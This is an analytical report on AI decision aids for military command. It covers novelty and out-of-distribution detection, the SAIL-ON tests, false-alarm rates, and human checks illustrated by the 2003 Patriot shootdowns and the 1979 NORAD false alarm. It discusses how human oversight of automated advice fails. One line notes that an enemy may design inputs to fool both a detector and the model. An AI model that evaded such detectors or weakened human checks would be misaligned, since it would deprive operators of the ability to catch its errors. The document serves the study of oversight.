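| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type | A launcher hunts the jet instead of guarding the depot |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | An enemy fighter appears mid-mission |

The types do not form a scale of difficulty. Even a seemingly simple change, a longer missile range, defeats the program in Scenario Zero. The jet follows a route that used to be safe, and the launchers shoot it down. The program doesn't detect the change, so it sends more aircraft the same way and loses them too. By contrast, a program given a missile range of 50 kilometres might treat a shot of 51 kilometres as novel, although the difference rarely matters. Chadwick and colleagues call this a nuisance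 novelty.

The program scores 1 point if it destroys the depot without loss, 0.5 if it turns back safely, and 0 if it loses an aircraft or runs out of time. The half-point sensibly rewards recognising a mission that should not go ahead. But the scheme also counts every win as proof that the program detected and understood the change, even though a program that happened to prefer a wide route around the launchers would win without detecting the change at all.

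Chadwick and colleagues report no scores for any program. Holder and colleagues say the programs eventually had to handle all eight types in a military setting, but do not give those results either. The moored barges off the island would be a new object, like the civilian town. The town example at least shows that a designer working through such a list might think of civilians.

### Results in Monopoly

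A change to a game could be subtle. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) describes an apparently minor change to a Monopoly board that makes players less likely to land on properties of the same colour in succession. Owning the whole colour group then earns less, so a player who pays the usual price for it overpays.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how one team's Monopoly program did in an independent evaluation. Each trial had 100 games against three simple opponents. The codes CN, AN and RN probably stand for new classes, attributes and representations. A selection of the results:

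| Change | Detected | Best rival's detection | Games won | Best rival's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| CN, easy | 40% | 20% | 71.1% | 58.4% |
| CN, hard | 48% | 24% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| AN, medium | 90% | 90% | 94.4% | 68.5% |
| AN, hard | 75% | 20% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| RN, hard | 32% | 20% | 81.6% | 67.7% |

Across all nine kinds of change in the evaluation, the correlation between the program's detection rate and its win rate is only about 0.17. With the hard CN change, the program detected novelty twice as often as any rival but won only 28.9 per cent of games, little more than the 25 per cent expected if all four players were equally good. A rival that detected at most 24 per cent of the changes won 43.2 per cent of games. With the hard RN change, the program missed two-thirds of the changes but won more often than in the normal game.

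These are one team's results from the middle of the programme, against weak opponents. But Holder and colleagues also concluded from SAIL-ON as a whole that performing well after a change did not depend directly on detecting it. Some programs still performed well because their method did not rely on whatever had changed. Identifying the type of change did not help much either.

### Confidence, distance and disagreement

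Most novelty detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input when the score passes a threshold. The simplest use the model's confidence as the score and flag inputs for which it is low. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that low confidence means the model cannot distinguish between the labels it was trained on, which is different from the input being new. A familiar picture with two objects can produce low confidence, and a new kind of object can produce high confidence, as seems to have happened with the Air Force's missile recogniser.

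In tests of several confidence scores on 14 image models, more than 60 per cent of novel images passed as familiar on average when the threshold was set so that 5 per cent of familiar images caused false alarms. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports similar figures of 53 to 60 per cent for three such scores. The error rate can be higher for text. A language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another was right 96 per cent of the time on familiar material, but with the threshold set the same way, over 92 per cent of examples from two other datasets passed as familiar.

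A detector can instead measure how far an input lies from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the list of features the model computes for the input, μ is their average in training and Σ describes how they normally vary together. An unusual value in a feature that hardly ever varies counts for a lot. The weakness is in the features, because a model learns only those that help it tell its own labels apart. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. It had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped. The detector's AUROC, the chance that a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

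Another method is to train several models on the same task and flag inputs on which they disagree. The models start from different random values or learn from different samples, so they tend to agree where data were plentiful and disagree elsewhere. However, models trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Li, Lu and colleagues also point out that disagreement shrinks as the training data grow, even on inputs that remain unfamiliar. A developer who added a million more simulated landings without barges might find that the models agreed more closely about barges.

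Adding a "something else" label does not solve the problem in general. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It then correctly labelled bottles and cans as "something else", but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Training a model to give low confidence on odd inputs also reduced its accuracy on distorted versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent. This matters in battle because a commander would rather have an aid keep working in rain than only detect it.

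All these tests used images or text. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, tested eight detectors on a policy trained by trial and error, which is closer to the TigerClaw commanders. The policy lands a spacecraft in a simple computer game, and the researchers disturbed its flights in nine ways. The best detector overall learned to predict the craft's next position and speed from its current state and action, and flagged large errors. Its average AUROC was 0.874, compared with 0.720 for disagreement and 0.649 for Mahalanobis distance. The best result for each of four disturbances shows how uneven detection was:

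| Disturbance | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the sensors | 0.999 |
| Sudden shift in the sensor readings | 0.997 |
| Readings that arrive late | 0.697 |
| Changed motion, but only while the main engine fires | 0.636 |

Late readings are hard to detect because each one looks normal, like the outdated record in the Minab case.

Related methods estimate how accurate a model will be on new, unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 1,444 models and 29 datasets. They worked for some changes in the data, such as artificial blur and noise, but not for all the complex changes that occur in the real world.

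### When a detector can be learned

Better methods will improve some of these figures, but there is also a mathematical limit. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022), which won an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, examined whether any algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the results.

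In their model, a share π of the inputs in service is novel and the rest is familiar. The algorithm trains on n familiar examples and learns nothing about π or about what the novel inputs look like. Detection is learnable if the expected gap between the algorithm's error and the best achievable error shrinks to zero as n grows:

E[R(A) − R(best)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0.

The same ε(n) must hold for every combination of familiar and novel inputs under consideration.

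This is impossible in general if familiar and novel inputs can overlap. Let f(x) be how often an input x occurs among familiar inputs and g(x) how often it occurs among novel ones. To make the fewest mistakes, a detector should flag x when

π · g(x) > (1 − π) · f(x).

Training data provide information only about f. Two wars could have the same f but different π and g, so the best decision about x would differ between them. The algorithm would have seen the same training data for both, so it couldn't adapt its decision. Bombers that fly exactly like airliners are an example of such an overlap.

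Separating the two kinds of input helps, but not always enough. Fang and colleagues prove that, for standard fully connected neural networks, detection is then learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Roughly, this is because every familiar input in a finite set eventually appears in training, so the detector can flag anything that hasn't. A game with fixed rules can meet this condition, but a battlefield does not in practice, because even if digital sensors have a finite number of possible readings, no developer could collect them all.

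The results are more encouraging under other conditions. If developers need to consider only a finite number of familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, this condition requires a single function that is close to the best possible both at classifying the familiar inputs and at flagging any of the novel ones under consideration. The theory also supports detecting images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

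Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic because detectors work reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, which roughly means that the amount of data needed may differ from case to case. This improves the theory, but it would be less useful to a developer preparing for a future war, who may not know which case applies and therefore how much data is enough.

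### How many alarms are real

As in the example of the nuclear cargoes, most alarms will be false if novel inputs are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of an aid's inputs are novel, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Of 1,000 inputs, 20 are novel and 980 are familiar. The detector raises 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so the share of real alarms is

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27 per cent.

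That example is generous compared with the results for confidence scores. The table adds a detector that flags only 40 per cent of novel inputs, and a version of the first detector with an invented stricter threshold:

| Novel inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Novel inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
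| 40% | 5% | 8 | 49 | 14% | 12 |
| 60% | 1% | 12 | 10 | 55% | 8 |

The share also depends on how common novelty is. If the rate were 10 per cent, as in the Good–Turing example, two-thirds of the first detector's alarms would be real. A lasting change is easier to detect than a single odd input. If two inputs in a row come from the same situation and both raise an alarm, the chance that the situation is novel rises from 27 to 87 per cent, provided the detector's errors are independent. SAIL-ON's programs could use repeated alarms because a change lasted for the rest of a trial, but the barges might appear only once.

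None of these studies tested a detector with a working staff, so how a staff would respond to the alarms is partly guesswork. If the 1,000 inputs arrived during a four-hour battle, an alarm would sound about every three and a half minutes. If each took ten minutes to check, checking them all would occupy about three officers. After a series of false alarms, a busy officer would have good reason to assume that the next one was false too, and might dismiss it or turn the detector off. The false alarms would probably also cluster at the worst times, because ambiguous but familiar inputs tend to set off confidence-based detectors, and battles produce many such inputs at once.

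### What happens after the alarm

Intelligence Community News' *DARPA introduces SAIL-ON program* reports that Senator described four steps for an AI system: recognise that the world has changed, work out how, adapt its response and update its model of the world. A novelty detector does only the first, so people have to do the rest if the aid cannot. They may well be better at it. Holder and colleagues report that people still outperformed AI programs when evaluators changed the physics in an Angry Birds simulator, though those players did not have to run a battle at the same time.

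The benefit of a detector therefore depends on how well the staff handle the cases it passes to them. The previous section's formula for the total failure rate, with q, p_in and p_out as before, can be extended to include them. Let c be the share of novel inputs that the detector flags, f the share of familiar inputs it flags by mistake, and b the share of flagged inputs on which the staff fail. If errors and alarms are otherwise unrelated, the total is

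(1 − q)[(1 − f) p_in + f b] + q[c b + (1 − c) p_out].

If 2 per cent of inputs are novel and, as in the previous section, the aid fails on 1 per cent of familiar inputs and half of novel ones, its overall failure rate without a detector is 2.0 per cent. With the first detector, the overall rate falls to 1.4 per cent if the staff fail on 5 per cent of flagged inputs. If they fail on 30 per cent, it rises to 3.0 per cent, because in every 1,000 inputs the false alarms take 49 familiar problems away from an aid that would have solved nearly all of them. The detector helps only if the staff fail on fewer than about 14 per cent of flagged inputs. The crews in DASH-3, who were working outside their normal training, did much worse than that. Staff could limit the damage by checking the aid's recommendation after an alarm instead of starting again, but that also takes time.

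In an unfamiliar situation, a jet can turn back, as in Scenario Zero, and a planning aid can withhold its recommendation until an officer has looked at the input. An air-defence crew with a missile on the way can do neither, so the designers of its decision aid need to choose a default action before the battle. *Out of Distribution Detection*, a post from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, recommends novelty detection only as a "last line of defense", behind thorough testing, monitors for known faults and a study of the conditions the system can handle. It also warns that an enemy may design inputs to fool both the detector and the model.

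On the night of the island landing, an alarm would warn the staff that the aid's training included nothing like this situation, however confident its plan looks. It would add little to the destroyer's report of the barges. The staff would still have to decide, with the landing ship already on its way, whether to fire, wait or choose another island.

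## Whether human checks catch the errors: Patriot, NORAD and current rules

Having a person make the final decision is the usual safeguard against unreliable advice, but it helps only if that person can tell when the advice is wrong. In 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In 1979 an exercise scenario appeared on live American warning screens as a Soviet nuclear attack, and people recognised the mistake within minutes. Both systems followed rules written by engineers and did not use machine learning, so the cases are weak evidence about how a learned model fails. They are better evidence about how people judge a machine's report that is presented as certain when they have very little time.

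### The Tornado

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors from the ground. Hawley, an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working with the system, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them.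 The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code, but received no answer, and the crew fired in self-defence.

Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land fitted them, because they covered the many types of missile available worldwide. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. Learned models often fail for the opposite reason, that their training examples were too narrow.

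The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power, which the cockpit did not always show. Ground crew had checked its encrypted mode before take-off, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The battery could read the encrypted mode but had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still answer in the simpler mode. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew spoke to their headquarters through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

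The Patriot crew served as a human check, but they had about one minute to decide, and their training discouraged them from using even that. It had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

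The American investigation was narrower, at least in its public form. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the investigation blamed the misidentification on the failed IFF and found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent. The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the aircraft's IFF. The British account is more useful to anyone designing a check because it explains why one device's failure to respond was enough for an aircraft to be shot down.

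### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any further shot. Patriot units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone returned it to ready. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed on 2 April.

The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused them to fire. He either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure. The interceptor, which uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight, found no missile and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

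US Central Command gave a different account of how the error began. According to a December 2004 Washington Post report, reposted by the AI Incident Database, a battery mistook the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which then labelled the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, the command centre was supposed to catch the error but repeated it.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) examines the Tornado's loss with a method that looks for dangerous interactions between parts of a system, including parts that work as designed. That idea fits the F/A-18 case even better because,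 although the radar went wrong, the standby rule and the automatic mode each worked as intended, and together they caused a precaution to result in a launch.

### What earlier tests had shown

One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there are friendly aircraft as well as missiles. Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode could not reliably handle ambiguous tracks, and in its first guidance the Army told crews not to use it.

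In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's ballistic missiles left too little time for manual control, so Patriot crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley says the Army came away too confident in that mode, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. He warned about this in a 1992 paper, and similar incidents occurred in later operational tests. He has an interest in showing that he was right, but the Defense Science Board (2005), an outside panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reached much the same conclusion. It found that largely automatic operation and training to trust the software would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for conditions in Iraq in 2003.

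The panel's figures show how poor the match was. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed every one. During the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot wrongly engaged two aircraft, which made up 18 per cent of its eleven engagements, although the rate per sortie was low, at one in 20,500.

No exercise could have measured so low a rate, because by the 3/n rule it would take about 61,500 flights without an error to show that Patriot wrongly engages fewer than one friendly flight in 20,500. Testers could still find the causes, and they had found some of them before the war. The Defense Science Board says that the encrypted IFF performed very poorly in the war, that many training exercises had already revealed this, and that it was puzzled why nobody had pushed through a lasting fix. Unlike the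 problem with the moored barges, this weakness was known before battle and left uncorrected.

### The 1979 false alarm

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters, showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear attack. In *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, Wright (2015) notes that the display had all the signs of an attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not look like a local glitch.

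According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes later satellites had still not detected any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation. The group says a technician had mistakenly loaded a training exercise tape into a live NORAD computer. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* gives the apparent cause as routine testing of an overworked computer system, which puts less of the blame on one person.

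A novelty detector would not have helped, because the tape contained a familiar input, the kind of attack NORAD's computers were built to report. As with the outdated record in the Minab case, only evidence from another source could expose the error.

*False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (Unredacted, 2012) quotes an account of one such night. William Odom, a military aide, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, about a Soviet launch and later told him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back and expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, but he had decided to wait for confirmation before waking the president. A minute before Brzezinski planned to call Carter, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive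 dates the call to 9 November 1979, but another account dates it to June 1980, after a different false alarm. The story is therefore uncertain evidence about the exercise tape, though it does describe how the check was supposed to work.

Finding the cause took longer than finding the error. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a White House memorandum dated 21 November, Odom was still forwarding the defence secretary's explanation for the president to read. The officers on duty needed only a reason to doubt the screens, not an explanation of the cause.

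### Time, independent evidence and authority to refuse

The three cases differ in several ways that affected whether people could catch the error:

| | Tornado | F/A-18 | NORAD, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge | About one minute | Very short | Six minutes before the decision not to retaliate |
| Evidence from another source | IFF, which was silent; weak link to headquarters | Command post, which accepted the missile track | Satellites, which showed no missiles |
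| Ability to refuse | Crew could hold fire, but doctrine favoured early shots | Director could keep launchers on standby or abort the shot | Leaders could wait, and forces could stand down |
| Result | Two dead | One dead | No attack |

Time mattered less than what arrived during it. Six minutes with only the NORAD screens would have given officers six minutes to look at the same false attack. A standard formula shows how much a second source adds. Let L₁ be how many times more likely the first report is if the attack is real than if it is not, and L₂ the same ratio for the second source. If the two sources err independently, then

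odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂.

Suppose the odds of an attack on a given morning are 1 to 10,000, and an alarm is a thousand times more likely during a real attack than without one. The alarm raises the odds to 1 to 10. Now suppose satellites report no attack, and that they would detect 99 per cent of real attacks and raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio for that report, L₂, is 0.01/0.99, or about one in a hundred, so the odds fall to roughly 1 to 1,000. If the second check were instead a screen fed by the same computer as the first, it would show the attack whether or not it was real. L₂ would then be 1, and the odds would stay at 1 to 10. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the value of a second check depends on whether it has its own source of data.

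The formula also shows how an unreliable IFF weakened the Patriot crews' evidence. A missile never answers an IFF signal. If a share f of friendly aircraft also fail to answer, silence multiplies the odds of a missile by 1/f, which is 100 when f is 1 per cent but only 10 when f is 10 per cent. The public summary of the Defense Science Board's report gives no failure rate, but a crew that knew how badly the device had performed in exercises would have had good reason to treat silence as weak evidence.

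A staff officer who reviews an aid's plan against the same report the aid received is like someone looking at the second screen. The officer may notice faulty reasoning but cannot discover that the report is false. In the Chinese ship episode, officials found the error only when armed teams were ready to board.

Independent evidence is of little use to a crew that cannot put it together. Two decades after the Patriot incidents, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg failed to recognise two American jets and fired on them in the Red Sea, during the deployment of the carrier Harry S. Truman. They hit one jet, whose crew ejected, and missed the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an inquiry called the incident entirely avoidable and found that the captain had a poor grasp of what was happening around his ship. Rushed training, failed equipment and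 repeated miscommunication had contributed.

### When reliability makes people careless

Automation bias is a likely factor in the Patriot incidents, and Hawley names unwarranted trust in the system as a major contributor. He writes that this trust grows over long periods without errors, and operators stop making checks. They also lose touch with the details of a task that the machine normally does, so they notice a problem late and need time to work out what is going on. A general described the work to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

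The incidents do not show how much bias toward trusting the machine contributed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the machine, but the Army had told them to, and they had almost no other information. A sceptical crew that also received no IFF reply might have fired too. To separate bias from a lack of information, experimenters would have to show trained crews the same tracks with and without the machine's label, make some labels wrong, and count how often the crews followed them.

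Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, reports a stronger claim by the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues. They argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people watch an unreliable system more closely. Some arithmetic shows when this holds. If a share e of an aid's recommendations is wrong and the staff catch a share c of the wrong ones, the share of all recommendations that are wrong and get through is

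e × (1 − c).

Suppose a developer improves an aid so that its error rate on familiar problems falls from 10 to 1 per cent. The staff then check its output less carefully and catch 20 per cent of its errors instead of 80. On unfamiliar problems, both the old and new versions are wrong half the time.

| | Aid's error rate | Errors caught | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar problems, old aid | 10% | 80% | 2% |
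| Familiar problems, improved aid | 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Unfamiliar problems, old aid | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Unfamiliar problems, improved aid | 50% | 20% | 40% |

On familiar problems, the improved aid is safer even with careless staff, so Zerilli's claim does not hold there. But if one problem in ten is unfamiliar, the improvement raises the overall rate of uncaught errors from 2.8 to 4.7 per cent. With these figures, the improved aid is worse overall once unfamiliar problems exceed about 4 per cent of the total. An aid with an excellent record in wargames could have the same effect, because the record gives staff a reason to check less carefully but provides no evidence of how the aid handles problems that no game contained.

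Patriot's nine successful engagements had the same limitation. All were against ballistic missiles, so they did not show that the system could recognise an anti-radiation missile.

### Whether judgement can be left to people

A common argument accepts that machines will get better at prediction and gives people a different task. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, hold that better machine prediction makes human judgement matter more. Prediction estimates what is there or what will happen, while judgement settles what the possible outcomes are worth. For a Patriot crew the distinction can be written as a rule. Let p be the chance that a track is a missile, M the harm if the crew lets a missile through, and F the harm if they shoot down a friend. They should fire when

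p × M > (1 − p) × F, that is, when p > F / (F + M).

A machine can estimate p, but however good its estimate, people still have to supply M and F, which determine the threshold for firing. The crew should fire when p is above 50 per cent if both harms are equally bad, but only when it is above 80 per cent if shooting a friend is four times as bad.

The Tornado shootdown complicates this division of labour because people had exercised their judgement earlier, when they wrote broad criteria, loose rules of engagement and a doctrine of early fire. In the minute before the launch, the crew mostly applied those choices. An aid that recommends strikes will likewise contain somebody's decisions about acceptable harm, and a commander who approves its plan in a hurry may adopt those decisions without knowing what they are.

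Hunter and Bowen (2023) object, more fundamentally, that command needs a kind of inference that learning from past data cannot supply. Philosophers call it abduction, and Pfaff describes it as reasoning to the best explanation. In the island landing, counting earlier landings will not tell the staff why several hundred civilians are sitting on unlit barges. Red may have put them there as a shield, or they may be fleeing the island. The staff would have to think of such explanations and then work out what else they would expect to see under each, such as guards on the barges if the civilians are a shield, or luggage on the decks if they are fleeing.

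The objection is convincing for a policy like the TigerClaw commanders, which turns unit positions into moves. It is less clearly right about language models, which also learn from past texts but can propose explanations for an odd report and list ways to test them. Experiments are needed to show how good those explanations are, and the models in WARBENCH did badly when reports conflicted. That result is evidence of a present weakness, but it doesn't prove that learning from data can never overcome it.

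Gallitelli (2025) applies the ideas of Carl von Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist of war, to COA-GPT. Clausewitz wrote that even simple things are difficult in war because of accidents, delays and misunderstandings, which he called friction. COA-GPT's trials involved very little friction because the simulator was predictable and the enemy was scripted. A high score in those trials is therefore weak evidence that a plan would work if orders arrived late or a bridge was blocked. This criticism applies to the test at least as much as to the model, and a simulator with more friction could answer part of it.

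Defenders of decision aids can fairly reply to all three arguments that an aid should be compared with real commanders, not ideal ones. Officers also learn from exercises, and events surprise them too. Patriot's crews had practised on generic threats, and an Army board criticised their training for favouring rote drills over critical thinking. Hawley says such training makes operators brittle in the same sense as the software. In DASH-3, fewer than half of the human plans were viable.

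The reply shows that people are fallible, but not that they err in the same cases as the machine or would do equally badly with the barges. A person brings knowledge from outside the exercise, can telephone someone, and can decide that the question itself is wrong. Brzezinski had already concluded that the attack was real, but he waited for confirmation and so did not act on it. The Patriot crews had the same human abilities but no opportunity to use them. The case for human judgement therefore depends on working conditions that let people use these abilities, and an armed force that puts speed first may remove those conditions.

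### Rules for using the aids

*Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) concludes that operators should weigh the options when they have time, but that a more automatic mode may be necessary when they have very little. The study rests on a literature review, expert discussions and analysis of scenarios, not on trials with crews. The Tornado case suggests that designers should also ask what new information will arrive before the last safe moment to act, and have the system keep the decision open until then. A short wait would probably have been enough for the Patriot crew.

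CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes rules for units that use decision aids. Commanders should set when, where and in what context staff may use an aid, and adjust its settings as risks change. Operators should receive thorough training, and those involved in lethal operations should also take examinations. Their units should be certified regularly. Each unit should also have an officer responsible for AI who records the system's faults and the users' mistakes, much as the services already record other accidents.

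Patriot's history supports these proposals and also shows how they can fail. The Army began with a sensible limit on context, an instruction not to use automatic mode, but dropped it after the mode seemed to succeed in the 1991 Gulf War. Success against ballistic missiles should not have counted as evidence that the mode was safe to use around many friendly aircraft. Whoever sets such a limit needs to state what evidence would justify lifting it.

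Crew qualification has a similar weakness. The British inquiry called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained. The crew had met the Army's requirements, but these did not include enough practice with false alarms. Hawley recommends training on hard cases that teach crews when to trust the system and when to question it. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its courses and tells trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short, that operators left the job before they became proficient, and that the old errors returned when tests departed from the script. Tests of how a crew handles surprise have to include events it has not rehearsed.

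Records of incidents are also useless unless someone must act on them. The Army had warnings from the exercise results on IFF, the near misses of 1991 and Hawley's paper. CSET proposes that the responsible officer report incidents to a higher authority. This is necessary, but that authority would also need the power to restrict an aid until its developers had fixed the fault. NORAD did correct its fault after 1979, by adopting procedures that kept training tapes off the main system.

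Pfaff accepts reliability as a standard for software that identifies vehicles, because people can check its answers. He wants commanders to use a different standard for plans and forecasts of enemy intentions, since a failed plan may still have been the best one available and a successful one may have rested on bad reasoning. They would judge how well the whole system of people, software and procedures fits its surroundings, asking whether the system presents the relevant facts clearly, produces plausible explanations, and revises them in response to feedback.

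Asking these questions about Patriot in 2003 would have drawn attention to the missing communications equipment and the overconfident training as well as the software, which makes them more useful than a score for the machine alone. But Pfaff offers no measurements or trials, and his approach relies on improvement over repeated cycles. He compares a military system to a predator, which can miss some of its prey and survive, but a single mistake by a military system can kill a friendly crew. Adapting how an aid is used during a war is also risky, because each change creates an untested system even if the software stays the same. After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units changed their procedures within days, and the new standby rule led directly to the loss of the F/A-18.

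The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. Delay is certainly risky. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence, and approval from higher up often takes longer than the time available to stop a ballistic missile. The restriction did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley, despite his criticism, also thinks that defence against a large missile attack must be highly automated.

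That reasoning applies to decisions made in seconds during battle, but militaries adopt AI over months and years. Safety checks during adoption need not slow any decision in combat. The Army had twelve years between the two wars with Iraq to repair the IFF, tighten the missile criteria and teach crews about false alarms, and none of those changes would have delayed a shot at a real ballistic missile.
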